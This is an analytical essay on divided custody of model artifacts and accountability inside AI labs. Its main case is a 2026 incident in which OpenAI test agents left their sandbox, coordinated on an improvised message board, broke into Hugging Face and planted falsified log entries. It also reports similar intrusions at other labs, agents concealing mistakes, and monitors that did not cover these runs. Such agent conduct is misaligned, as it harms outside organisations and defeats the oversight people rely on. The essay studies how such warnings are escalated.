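# Divided custody of model artifacts and responsibility for incidents in AI labs

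## What model artifacts are, who holds them and what it means to answer for them

A frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its time, is a collection of files and records. A model artifact is anything a lab makes or keeps to build, run or examine a model: the training data, the reward signals, the weights, the settings used with them, the test results and the logs. Custody of an artifact means practical control over it, the power to read, change, copy or delete it. Different teams usually have custody of different artifacts, and at a large lab one person would rarely have custody of everything that shapes how a model behaves.

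The division matters most when something goes wrong, because an investigator then has to work out which team knew of the danger, which team could have stopped it and who must explain it. This happened in the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where warnings stayed with separate teams. Political theorists had described much the same problem in government decades earlier, and their terms are still the best available.

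### From data collection to daily use

Labs publish little about which team can read or change which artifact. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), even dealings between companies are poorly documented. The team names below are therefore typical rather than taken from any particular lab, and the example model is an invented coding assistant.

A data team first gathers web pages, books and computer code, removes duplicates and unwanted material, and keeps the resulting dataset. A careful team also keeps a provenance record, which lists where an artifact came from, who worked on it and what they did. A training team then feeds the data through a neural network on thousands of chips, often for months. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. At intervals, the software saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that point in training. After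 an incident, an investigator can compare an early checkpoint with a late one to see roughly when a behaviour appeared. The training team, or the infrastructure team that runs the chips, usually holds the checkpoints.

At this stage the model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. A post-training team collects example answers and human rankings of alternative answers. It also writes graders, which are programs or other models that score the model's attempts at a task. The scores are reward signals, so further training makes highly scored behaviour more likely. If one grader gives the coding assistant extra credit for leaving a tidy folder, the model can earn it by deleting files. People on the data and infrastructure teams may never see the grader's rule.

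Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, identifies four human sources of a model's conduct: the data, the preference rankings, the written principles the developer trains the model to follow, and the thresholds the developer tests it against. Training merges the first three into one set of weights. A flaw in any of them can reach every copy of the model unless someone catches it later, and a bad answer seldom shows which source produced it.

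An evaluation or safety team tests the checkpoints and holds the scores and the transcripts of what the model did in each trial. One transcript among thousands may show the assistant emptying a folder. The results go to whoever has the decision right over release. A decision right is recognised authority to take a particular decision, such as stopping a training run or approving a launch. For a launch, it often belongs to an executive who has read a summary of the results.

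Product and serving teams then put the model into use and hold its configuration, the settings around the weights that shape its behaviour. These include the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator gives the model before any user's message), the sampling settings that control how random the choice of each word is, the routing that sends each request to a particular server or model version, and the tool permissions. Permissions can make a harmless tendency damaging, for example when an assistant that tends to tidy folders is allowed to delete files. Once in use, the service produces deployment logs, which record what the model received, produced and did. Operations staff watch totals such as error rates, while a smaller group of security or user-safety staff may open individual conversations.

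*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar pipeline for machine learning in general, but notes that developers loop back through earlier stages until the model passes their tests. It adds that a harm can originate in a choice as small as a random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run. An investigator therefore has to establish both who held each artifact and which version of it went into the model that users received.

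### Why labs divide custody on purpose

Some of the division is ordinary specialisation. Few people have all the skills needed to filter a dataset the size of the web, synchronise thousands of chips and design a fair test for dangerous behaviour.

Security also gives labs good reason to limit how many people and machines have access to a model's weights. The weights are files, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, can train away its safeguards, and cannot be made to give the copy back. A researcher can still do a great deal by sending requests to the model or running approved jobs on it, without being able to copy the weights.

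Privacy also limits who can read users' conversations, which can include medical histories, legal disputes and unpublished code. A lab that let every engineer browse them would break its promises to users and, in many countries, the law. Sensible access rules require staff to give a reason each time they read a conversation, and they log the access. Under such rules, the engineer who could correct the tidy-folder grader may not be allowed to read the conversations in which files disappeared, and the staff who can read them may not know that the grader exists.

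All of these are good reasons. Giving everyone access to everything would make incidents easier to diagnose, but also make theft and snooping easier. So the more promising changes concern who must pass on what they know, who may act on it and who must explain the result.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose the assistant deletes a customer's only copy of a project. Several people could be responsible, in different ways. The engineer who wrote the tidy-folder rule unintentionally helped cause the loss. The evaluation team was supposed to test for destructive commands. A manager who read the worrying transcript and kept quiet may deserve blame. An executive who had never heard of the grader may be accountable, meaning obliged to explain the outcome to someone who can question them, judge them and impose consequences.

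People often confuse these ideas in ordinary speech, and scholars sometimes do too. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) surveys the literature of several disciplines and cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations, which found 113 distinct conceptions of accountability. It also repeats an example of cause without accountability. A bus passenger leaves the seat between two strangers empty, and the strangers meet and later marry. The passenger helped bring about the marriage but owes nobody an account of it.

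Many companies use the words in yet another way, in a RACI matrix, which charts who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each activity. Several people can be responsible, meaning that they do the work, but only one is accountable, meaning that this person has yes-or-no authority over the activity. That definition combines the authority to decide with a duty to answer for the decision, and at a lab different people can easily hold the two. An engineer on night duty may have the authority to switch a model off, while an executive who had no part in the decision may have to answer for it to the board.

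### Accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum

In political science, Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability, the duty to answer for one's conduct, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is the person or organisation whose conduct is in question, and the forum may be a superior, a parliament, a court, an auditor or a journalist. The actor must explain and defend its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask for more and reach a verdict, which may have consequences for the actor.

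The actor first tells the forum what it did and why. The forum then questions the account and finally judges it. Consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation, and a body other than the forum may impose them. For example, an ombudsman often has no power to punish but can prompt a parliament that does. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, because otherwise, he argues, the actor is merely providing information.

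This is why Bovens does not accept transparency as a substitute for accountability. A lab that chooses to publish a postmortem, a written account of an incident, its causes and the changes that follow, is being transparent. However good the postmortem is, the lab is accountable in Bovens's sense only if someone can demand answers to further questions. The distinction is less sharp than it sounds, since he allows for informal and even self-imposed obligations, as with voluntary audits, and counts the media among possible forums. Customers who press for answers and can take their business elsewhere also come close to being a forum.

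Bovens wrote about European public bodies, which answer to parliaments, courts and auditors at once, each with its own criteria. He called this the problem of many eyes. A private lab may have fewer outside bodies that can compel an explanation. In practice, the forum for most of its staff is a manager or an internal committee, and its value depends on what its members can see.

### The problem of many hands

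A forum can also face too many possible actors. Thompson (1980) called this "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, observing that many officials contribute in many ways to the decisions of a modern state, so it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He rejected the two usual responses, which place responsibility on the top of the hierarchy or on the group as a whole, because he thought both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to judge people individually, by what they caused and what they chose.

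Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem to computing in 1996. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, restate her argument at four levels: no one person in a company makes all the development decisions, different groups of engineers write different parts, the software depends on other software, and the fault may lie in the hardware. The last visible step before a harm is therefore often far from the decision behind it. With the coding assistant, the last step was an engineer switching on a permission, but the decision that mattered was the choice of a scoring rule some months earlier.

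Nissenbaum named three more barriers to accountability. The first is treating errors as inevitable "bugs", which machine learning encourages because even a good model errs at some expected rate. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with a promised accuracy of 94%. As long as it performs at that level, its developers can call any particular misdiagnosis expected. The second is blaming the computer. Singhal sees this in talk of a model that has "gone rogue", and replies that only people and institutions can answer for what happened, each according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. The third is ownership without liability, which means claiming to own software while disclaiming responsibility for what it does.

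Bovens lists four ways for a forum to cut through many hands:

- **Corporate:** the forum holds the organisation itself to account and leaves aside who did what inside it.
- **Hierarchical:** the person at the top answers to the outside world, then calls subordinates to account.
- **Collective:** any member can answer for the whole. Bovens finds this hard to square with ordinary ideas of guilt, except in small bodies such as cabinets.
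- **Individual:** each person answers in proportion to what they actually contributed, as doctors do before a disciplinary tribunal.

He considers the individual approach the fairest, but it also needs the most evidence. People move on before their decisions take effect, so an organisation's conduct often results from "the interplay between fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, defends the individual approach with two refinements that suit a lab. The first is to describe the failure narrowly. No one person may have caused an oil spill, but someone may well have skipped the usual drilling precautions. The second limits the usual excuse of ignorance. Thompson argues that some patterns of fault are so common in organisations that a competent official should expect them, even without foreseeing the particular act. On that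 view, ignorance excuses an engineer who could not open the logs, but not a director who knew that test results rarely reached the product team.

Thompson concedes that individual faults can add up to less than the harm. He proposes naming overseers who must monitor the organisation's structure and repair it, so that someone is answerable for the next failure. He admits the irony that this increases the number of people involved. He also criticises inquiries that avoid naming individuals. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 reported failures to share information and launch operations but did not identify who had failed, which left little guidance for anyone redesigning those jobs.

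### Whether firms create the problem deliberately

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, are more critical of the problem of many hands than the discussion so far, which has treated it as a by-product of size. They study chains of companies that pass data to one another through cloud services. Each company can see its immediate partners and not much further, a limit they call the accountability horizon. A customer cannot inspect how the provider trained a model, the provider does not know what the customer will use it for, and in many cases nobody knows enough about both to assess the risk.

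They argue that providers arrange these chains to keep control and revenue while minimising legal accountability. Service agreements let a provider change or withdraw its product at will and disclaim responsibility for the consequences of its use. Providers also describe themselves as processors of customers' data, a role with limited duties in European law, even when they use the data to improve their own services. They contract out work such as data labelling to places with weaker labour and privacy protection. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) takes the argument to suggest that firms may introduce many hands strategically.

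The contract terms show that providers benefit from the division, but it is harder to establish whether anyone divided the work for that purpose, since low cost and specialisation would produce much the same chain. The argument also does not transfer neatly to teams inside one lab, because a customer can pursue the company whichever team made the mistake. The parallel is closer for individuals, since an executive who arranges never to receive test results gains an excuse.

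Bleher and Braun's *Diffused responsibility* (2022) offers a milder diagnosis than Cobbe and her co-authors did a year later. Writing about AI that recommends cancer treatments, Bleher and Braun distinguish diffusion, where several people could plausibly be responsible, from a gap, where nobody takes responsibility. They think gaps come from mismanaged diffusion and can be prevented. Their example of diffusion without a gap is German hospitals, where the head physician is legally responsible for a department, the management is responsible for staff and equipment, and a patient can still sue the attending doctor for malpractice. The example illustrates their argument, but they did not measure whether clearer rules lead to fewer gaps.

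Both diagnoses could be right, perhaps even about the same company, but they call for different remedies. A lab that has been careless can close its gaps by assigning duties more clearly. If the people who assign those duties benefit from the gaps, however, they have little reason to close them until a forum outside the lab can impose consequences.

### Five questions to put to every case

Proposals for dividing responsibility between companies rest on similar criteria. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) favours allocating it by contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. Kolt would assign legal liability by the ability to prevent harm and the resources to remedy it, and would also consider who had access to safety test results and who could alter the system. These criteria, combined with Bovens's forum, lead to five questions when applied inside a lab.

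1. **Who held the artifact?** Custody may itself be split, as when one team can read a log and another can delete it.
2. **Who saw the warning?** A warning may be a failed test, a complaint or an odd number on a chart. It also matters whether anyone escalated it, that is, passed it to someone with more authority or a wider view.
3. **Who could stop the harm?** This takes both the technical means and the decision right. An engineer with a switch and no permission to use it may wait, and so may a director with permission and no switch.
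4. **Who had to answer?** A full answer names the actor, the forum and the possible consequences. "The company" is only a start.
5. **Could investigators find the cause from the record?** Organisations decide which parts of a system to document and how to capture the data, a choice that *Accountability Capture* (2025) examines through a survey of organisations that use algorithmic systems. For the coding assistant, an investigator would need the grader as it stood during training, the transcript of the emptied folder, the permissions in force on the day and the log of the deletion, from four teams that may each have kept them for a different length of time.

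## OpenAI's Hugging Face incident of 2026 and the warnings that stayed with separate teams

In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, AI agents at OpenAI left their test environment and gained access to the internet. Over three days they broke into Hugging Face, where they obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories.

An agent is a model that works through a long task on its own using software tools. OpenAI had given these agents ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. To measure the models' full ability, it ran them without several of the safeguards in its public products. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. They were looking for a way to pass the test, often on tasks that may have had no legitimate solution, and nobody had told them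 to attack another company.

OpenAI's staff came across signs of trouble three times before the break-in. They investigated twice, but each time the agents either kept running or were soon running again.

### Who knew what, and when

The fullest dated account is the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. Much of it concerns a "message board" that the agents improvised by leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplies software packages. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, so the board was evidence that the isolation had failed.

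| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet against the rules. | OpenAI does not say. |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about scanning of the internal network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the message board. | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop. |
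| 4–6 July | The package service failed under the agents' activity. Responders found unauthorised accounts and signs of administrator-level control. | They took the service offline, rebuilt it and reported a flaw to its maker. |
| 7 July | Nothing new. | OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests. |
| 8–13 July | Nothing that OpenAI has reported, although agents were back on the internet and then inside Hugging Face. | The tests continued. |
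| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident. | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the incident had affected its own data. |
| 19 July | Another alert pointed to unusual account activity, which responders linked to ExploitGym. | They began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. |
| 20–21 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. | They contacted Hugging Face, established the link and blocked the test. OpenAI told the public the next day. |

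The clearest case of a warning that stayed with one team began in late May. The team that noticed the problem knew the two most important facts, that agents were exchanging messages and that some were getting onto the internet. About six weeks later, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were unaware of the board and of the messages' significance.

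The alert of 27 June is harder to explain that way. The responders who investigated it identified the message board that day, but the leaders of incident response still did not know about it nine days later. OpenAI has not published its reporting lines, but it looks as though information was not being passed up within the response organisation or across from research.

OpenAI also gives no reason for the advice to let the run continue. One plausible reason is that models are supposed to attack software in ExploitGym. A responder who traces attack-like behaviour to an ExploitGym run may therefore consider the alert explained without checking whether the agents were attacking the intended target.

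In early July the responders understood their task as repairing a damaged service, and they did it competently. Within two days they had removed shared credentials, blocked the route the agents had used to gain control and told the service's maker about the flaw. But part of the problem was in the model. The agents that set up a new board on 8 July ran on a model that OpenAI had trained during the weeks when the first board existed, and OpenAI thinks this training probably made the idea more obvious to them. Rebuilding the service wiped the old messages but did not change the weights. A security responder would have had little reason to think about the weights unless someone from research had explained what the model might have learned.

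OpenAI already held artifacts that contained other warning signs. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the July message board came from those 198. OpenAI found a more direct sign when it searched its training records after the incident. Attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system had become more common over one of the training runs behind the research model, and the model had sometimes earned reward for them. The staff who ran the training were therefore reinforcing, apparently without knowing it, behavior that the responders faced in July.

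The last delay was between the two companies. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) stresses that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July as a possible victim. Three days later, its responders reported credentials they had found, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Each company held part of the evidence, and they made the connection within a day of the 19 July alert, once they compared their findings.

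### Custody of the weights and of the monitoring

OpenAI took longer to lock down the model than to stop the test. By 23 July staff had reported that all work on the research model's family had been shut down, and OpenAI had locked the weights. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model and of models derived from it. On 29 July it identified an additional, low-traffic checkpoint from the same family and shut it down.

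OpenAI does not explain the late find, and a single case is weak evidence of general disorder. But it does show that locking "the model" depends on knowing which files count as the model. One research project can leave many checkpoints, some of which become the starting point for other models, and the person with authority to lock them may not know where they are. A provenance record of each checkpoint, its parent and its current uses would have given the responders a list to check against. OpenAI has since moved the family's checkpoints into restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original research locations.

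Monitoring was divided differently, by type of work. OpenAI had software that checks a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working, for signs of deception, cheating or sabotage. According to the technical report, the company had historically concentrated this monitoring on staff's use of coding agents and less on research runs. OpenAI's shorter summary from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), confirms that the monitors did not run on the evaluations in this incident. The tests therefore ran with reduced safeguards and with less oversight than an ordinary internal coding session might have had.

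OpenAI says that its present monitoring system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company used hindsight about this behaviour to improve the monitors it used in its investigation, so they will probably do better on this incident than on the next one. An alert also reached the responders on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and they investigated it and let the run continue, so an earlier page would have helped only if the person who received it had acted differently.

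### What OpenAI promises to change

OpenAI plans to extend its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan with a protocol for misalignment, meaning model behaviour at odds with what its developers intended. Most of the protocol was still unfinished in the August report, where OpenAI wrote that it "is developing" some parts and "will" define others.

Severity triggers would specify in advance which behaviours staff must escalate and how the company should respond at each severity level. OpenAI's examples include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which fit what the internal team saw in late May. With such a trigger in force, the team would not have had to decide for itself whether to report the odd notes in a package service to anyone else.

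The plan will also specify which teams must take part in a response. OpenAI says recognising these incidents can require expertise from alignment, safety, security and post-training staff. If someone who knew the model's training had joined the response on 5 July, the significance of the messages might have been clearer. This is a guess, because OpenAI has not disclosed who attended the meeting.

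OpenAI also says it will clarify who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart. It has not yet said which roles will hold any of these rights. The right to approve a restart deserves as much care as the right to stop. On 7 July the tests resumed after a repair of known security flaws, and within about a day the agents were on the internet again. A sensible rule would require the approver to confirm that someone had explained the agents' behaviour as well as fixed the service.

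The most concrete change is that OpenAI now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes when a monitor detects worrying activity. The most severe alerts page them at any hour, and the people paged may end the experiment. If they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The new rule makes pausing the default, whereas on 27 June staff needed a reason to stop. The only stated ground for continuing is that the alert is false. The 27 June alert was real, so the rule would have required a pause if it applied. It might not have applied, because it covers only the most severe alerts from the chain-of-thought monitors, and the June alert came from a network security tool. The late-May observation came from people. OpenAI says the wider protocol will cover reports from employees, but it has not set a time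 limit for them.

The rule is also somewhat unclear about who must act. It expects "those teams" to pause, so each team could assume that another is dealing with the problem. Similarly, doctors in one hospital study were less likely to follow up an abnormal result promptly when the alert went to two of them. OpenAI is working on software that would end a test if nobody answers the page, but this would not help when a responder answers, looks at the alert and leaves the decision to a colleague. Naming one person on each shift who must decide would be an easy addition.

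OpenAI has also made broader changes. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* describes a two-week pause in some training, a hold on the largest planned training run and a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework, the company's main document on severe risks. These changes show that senior leaders were willing to accept delays, but they are less relevant to whether an engineer who sees something strange will know whom to call.

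### What the report leaves out

The 38-page technical report gives the time of many of the agents' actions to the minute, but it is much less exact about people. OpenAI does not identify the team that saw the activity in late May, even by function, or say whether that team told anyone. It also does not say whether the on-call staff of 27 June had the right to stop the run themselves or could only advise, who received their advice, or who approved the restart of 7 July. Forlini points out that the report also omits the exact prompt that OpenAI's researchers gave the agents.

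OpenAI also described its responsibility differently in two documents it published the same day. In the technical report, it says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the summary, it says they "should have", and it lists weaknesses in escalation among the contributing causes. The summary is franker because "should have" concedes that somebody failed to do what the situation required, not only that an earlier response was possible. Even there, OpenAI accepts fault as a company without saying which role fell short.

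Withholding names is justified because staff who expect public blame may stop reporting problems, and a lab should want to encourage teams like the one that noticed the agents in May. That reasoning does not extend to roles. OpenAI could have written that the on-call security lead lacked authority to stop a research run, if that was the case, without exposing anyone. Thompson's complaint about the inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001 applies here, because a reader who wants to redesign these jobs cannot tell which one failed.

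So far, the oversight bodies OpenAI has named are largely its own. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses safeguards and makes recommendations to the leadership, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security. OpenAI says its remedies have gone through these governance processes, but it does not say what either body asked or whether either had heard about the warnings before 20 July. It says a separate review of how it responds to alignment incidents is continuing, so some of this may still become public.

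Outside bodies with legal powers may get more answers. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve internal documents. With a subpoena, Alabama's attorney general can ask who received the late-May observation and expect a reply, and is therefore a forum in Bovens's sense.

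### The outside review and its terms

OpenAI also invited in three researchers, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days on OpenAI's premises. About 1,200 agents used the message board during the July tests, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

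The terms of the review limited what it could establish about responsibility. OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the observation in late May and the discovery on 19 and 20 July. The alert of 27 June and the outage fell within that period, but almost all the data the reviewers examined came from 7 July or later. Of the seven questions in the agreement, six resembled ones that METR had proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. All seven concerned the models, their instructions and the test. The review did not cover the effectiveness of the safeguards, OpenAI's investigation or its planned remedies. It therefore neither confirms nor contradicts OpenAI's account of what its staff knew.

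Within those limits, the reviewers had considerable independence. They took no payment and secured in advance the right to describe the scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the reviewers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they note in the text. They spoke to nine researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' reasoning. The visit was planned for two days, and OpenAI invited them back twice when the first datasets proved inadequate.

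Wijk and colleagues still depended on OpenAI, because they could request data but not search the company's systems for it. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, for much of the reading and analysis. OpenAI supplied the roughly $400,000 in credits that this required. They say they noticed no specific case of the model lying but could not rule out misleading analysis. They also found that agents had planted small falsified entries, as experiments, in about 7% of the transcripts, which shows why a lab must keep its logs where the system they record cannot alter them.

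### What other labs found when they looked back

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and halted all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July. By the end of the month it had reached two of them, and neither had detected the intrusion.

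Anthropic had held the transcripts for up to three months, but nobody had read them with this question in mind, so no one had seen a warning and failed to pass it on. The cause was a mismatch between two companies' parts of the setup. Anthropic's prompt told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment from Irregular, an outside partner, did have access. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding and says neither side knew of the faulty configuration until the review. This is a small example of the accountability horizon that Cobbe and colleagues describe, because each company could see its own part of the arrangement and relied on an assumption about the other's.

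Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in keeping with a blameless approach to postmortems. This rule helps get repairs done, because neither company can wait for the other, but it does not establish who should have checked the connection before the first run.

The first search was also incomplete. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set that its scan had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. An external request for records led to the discovery, even though Anthropic already had every reason to search thoroughly.

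The follow-up also changed Anthropic's explanation. In July Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures, since the models kept stating that everything around them was simulated. Its researchers later reran the models from points partway through the transcripts, with altered evidence. One model, Claude Mythos 5, mostly carried on even when the signs that it was on the real internet were clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed. This kind of experiment requires a working copy of the model. Wijk and colleagues could not query OpenAI's research model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. A lab that cuts off access to a dangerous model therefore needs a controlled way for investigators to run it.

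Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader than OpenAI's was. It runs for eight weeks with an option to extend, covers transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information with the investigators. Permission to share this information could matter most for establishing who knew what, because transcripts record what the models did and only employees can explain their own actions.

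Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) traces it, like Anthropic's incidents, to configuration errors. In a letter to Meta two days later, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned how the company governs decisions to reduce a model's safeguards during tests. This question about a decision right could equally be put to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both run their tests with safeguards removed.

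Google, by contrast, knew in July of three intrusions by its Gemini models but disclosed them only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked in September, according to Willison's (2026) discussion of the newspaper's report. Google's reason was that the models had caused no harm and had stopped once they identified the systems as real. That reason is not absurd, but acting on it left Google as the only judge of whether the intrusions mattered.

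### Six more incidents at OpenAI

OpenAI faced the same criticism in September, when outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by its agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour.

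OpenAI published the rules on 16 September together with six more incidents. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, list models that concealed mistakes, searched for other people's credentials and uploaded files to public sites without asking. In one of the six, models used the internal package service as a message board during training. Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October, while OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes behaviour observed in the last six months. Both could be true if OpenAI noticed the October behaviour only months later, which would fit the pattern at Anthropic.

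Under the framework, any employee may flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment staff then review it. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. It allows more time for complex cases that involve other companies. If the reviewers overrule an employee who thinks an incident should be made public, the employee can take it to senior leadership.

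This gives a team like the one in late May a recognised place to report what it has seen, and a second route if the first fails. But its main purpose is disclosure, and a report that reaches the public in six business days may be too late to stop a run. The company also keeps the final decision. The framework is voluntary, and outside rules may not cover such incidents. The founder of a watchdog group told Fortune (2026) that existing US transparency laws would not cover these events, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the wiki case fits none of the reporting categories in the European code OpenAI has signed.

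## Anthropic's serving faults of 2025 and the limits on reading user logs

In August and early September 2025, three faults made Anthropic's AI model, Claude, give some users worse answers, although its weights had not changed. The faults were in serving, which means receiving a request, running the model on it and returning the answer. Unlike the hacking tests of 2026, the faults affected a public product, so much of the evidence was in customers' private conversations, which Anthropic's engineers could read only under restrictions.

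Users began complaining in early August. At first this looked like normal variation in user feedback, and Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the faults overlapped, which made them hard to separate.

### How each fault worked

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A routing program first sends the request to a server, which uses the model's weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token. A sampling program then picks one. The three faults affected the routing, the probabilities and the sampling.

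The routing fault began on 5 August. Anthropic was preparing servers for a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens at once, and the routing program mistakenly sent them some shorter requests. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers misrouted many more. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Anthropic does not explain why these servers gave worse answers to short requests.

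About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. This figure can be so much higher than 0.8% because a programmer may send dozens of requests in a day. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, 45 requests would give a 30% chance of at least one error. In practice the chances were not independent. The routing was "sticky", so a follow-up message usually went to the same server as the one before it, and an affected user could get a run of poor answers.

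The second fault was a configuration error that Anthropic introduced on 25 August on servers using TPUs, Google's AI chips. A setting meant to speed up the model occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some people who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors.

The third fault had a longer history. Claude's sampling program picks each token from only the most probable ones, usually enough to make up 99% or 99.9% of the total probability. It therefore has to rank the tokens, but their probabilities are spread over many chips because the model is too large for one. Anthropic used a shortcut called approximate top-k, which finds the most probable tokens quickly but may make small mistakes among the unlikely ones.

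In December 2024, engineers had noticed that the most probable token sometimes vanished from the ranking. The model calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, had the chip run some steps with more precise 32-bit numbers. In a simplified example, one step might record the top probability as 0.4012 and another round it to 0.4004. A test that keeps only tokens scoring at least 0.4012 would then discard the top token. The engineers added a workaround.

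On 26 August 2025 Anthropic released new sampling code that dealt with the mismatch, and removed the workaround as no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate error in approximate top-k, which sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on the model's configuration and how many requests the chips were processing together. The same prompt could work once and fail the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome. A better provenance record for the workaround would probably not have helped, because the engineers did not know everything it was protecting against.

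| Fault | Began | Known reach | First fix | Time to first fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, rising to 16% in the worst hour | 4 September | 30 days |
| Corrupted probabilities | 25 August | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4; share not published | 2 September | 8 days |
| Compiler error in ranking tokens | 26 August | Haiku 3.5, and probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests; share not published | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | 9 and 17 days |

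Ordinary outages are much easier to find than the 2025 faults, because a failed request produces an error code that software can count. On 16 June 2026, about a tenth of requests to several Claude models failed. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) dates the start to 17:23 UTC and the first notice of an investigation to 17:29, and the outage ended in about two hours. In 2025 the servers returned fluent but poorer answers, which standard monitoring would have recorded as successes.

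### Same weights, different behaviour

Anthropic had faced similar complaints about Claude 3 in the spring of 2024. Willison (2024) quotes the reply of Jason Clinton, an Anthropic employee, that the model was a static file which never changed, and that every server loaded the same file and ran "exactly the same software". Clinton therefore saw no possible source of drift. He may have been right about Claude 3, but his argument depended on both the weights and the software being the same, and in August 2025 the software was not.

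Even without a fault, identical weights can give different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that commercial models vary even at temperature zero, where the sampling program always takes the most probable token. One reason is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Chips that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore rank two almost equally probable tokens differently, and the rest of the output may then diverge.

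*Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the accuracy of one small reasoning model varied by up to 9% when only the number of requests processed together and the number and version of the chips changed. This is the largest effect in the paper and may not carry over to a model like Claude, but it suggests how much harmless-looking variation an engineer may have to rule out before calling something a fault.

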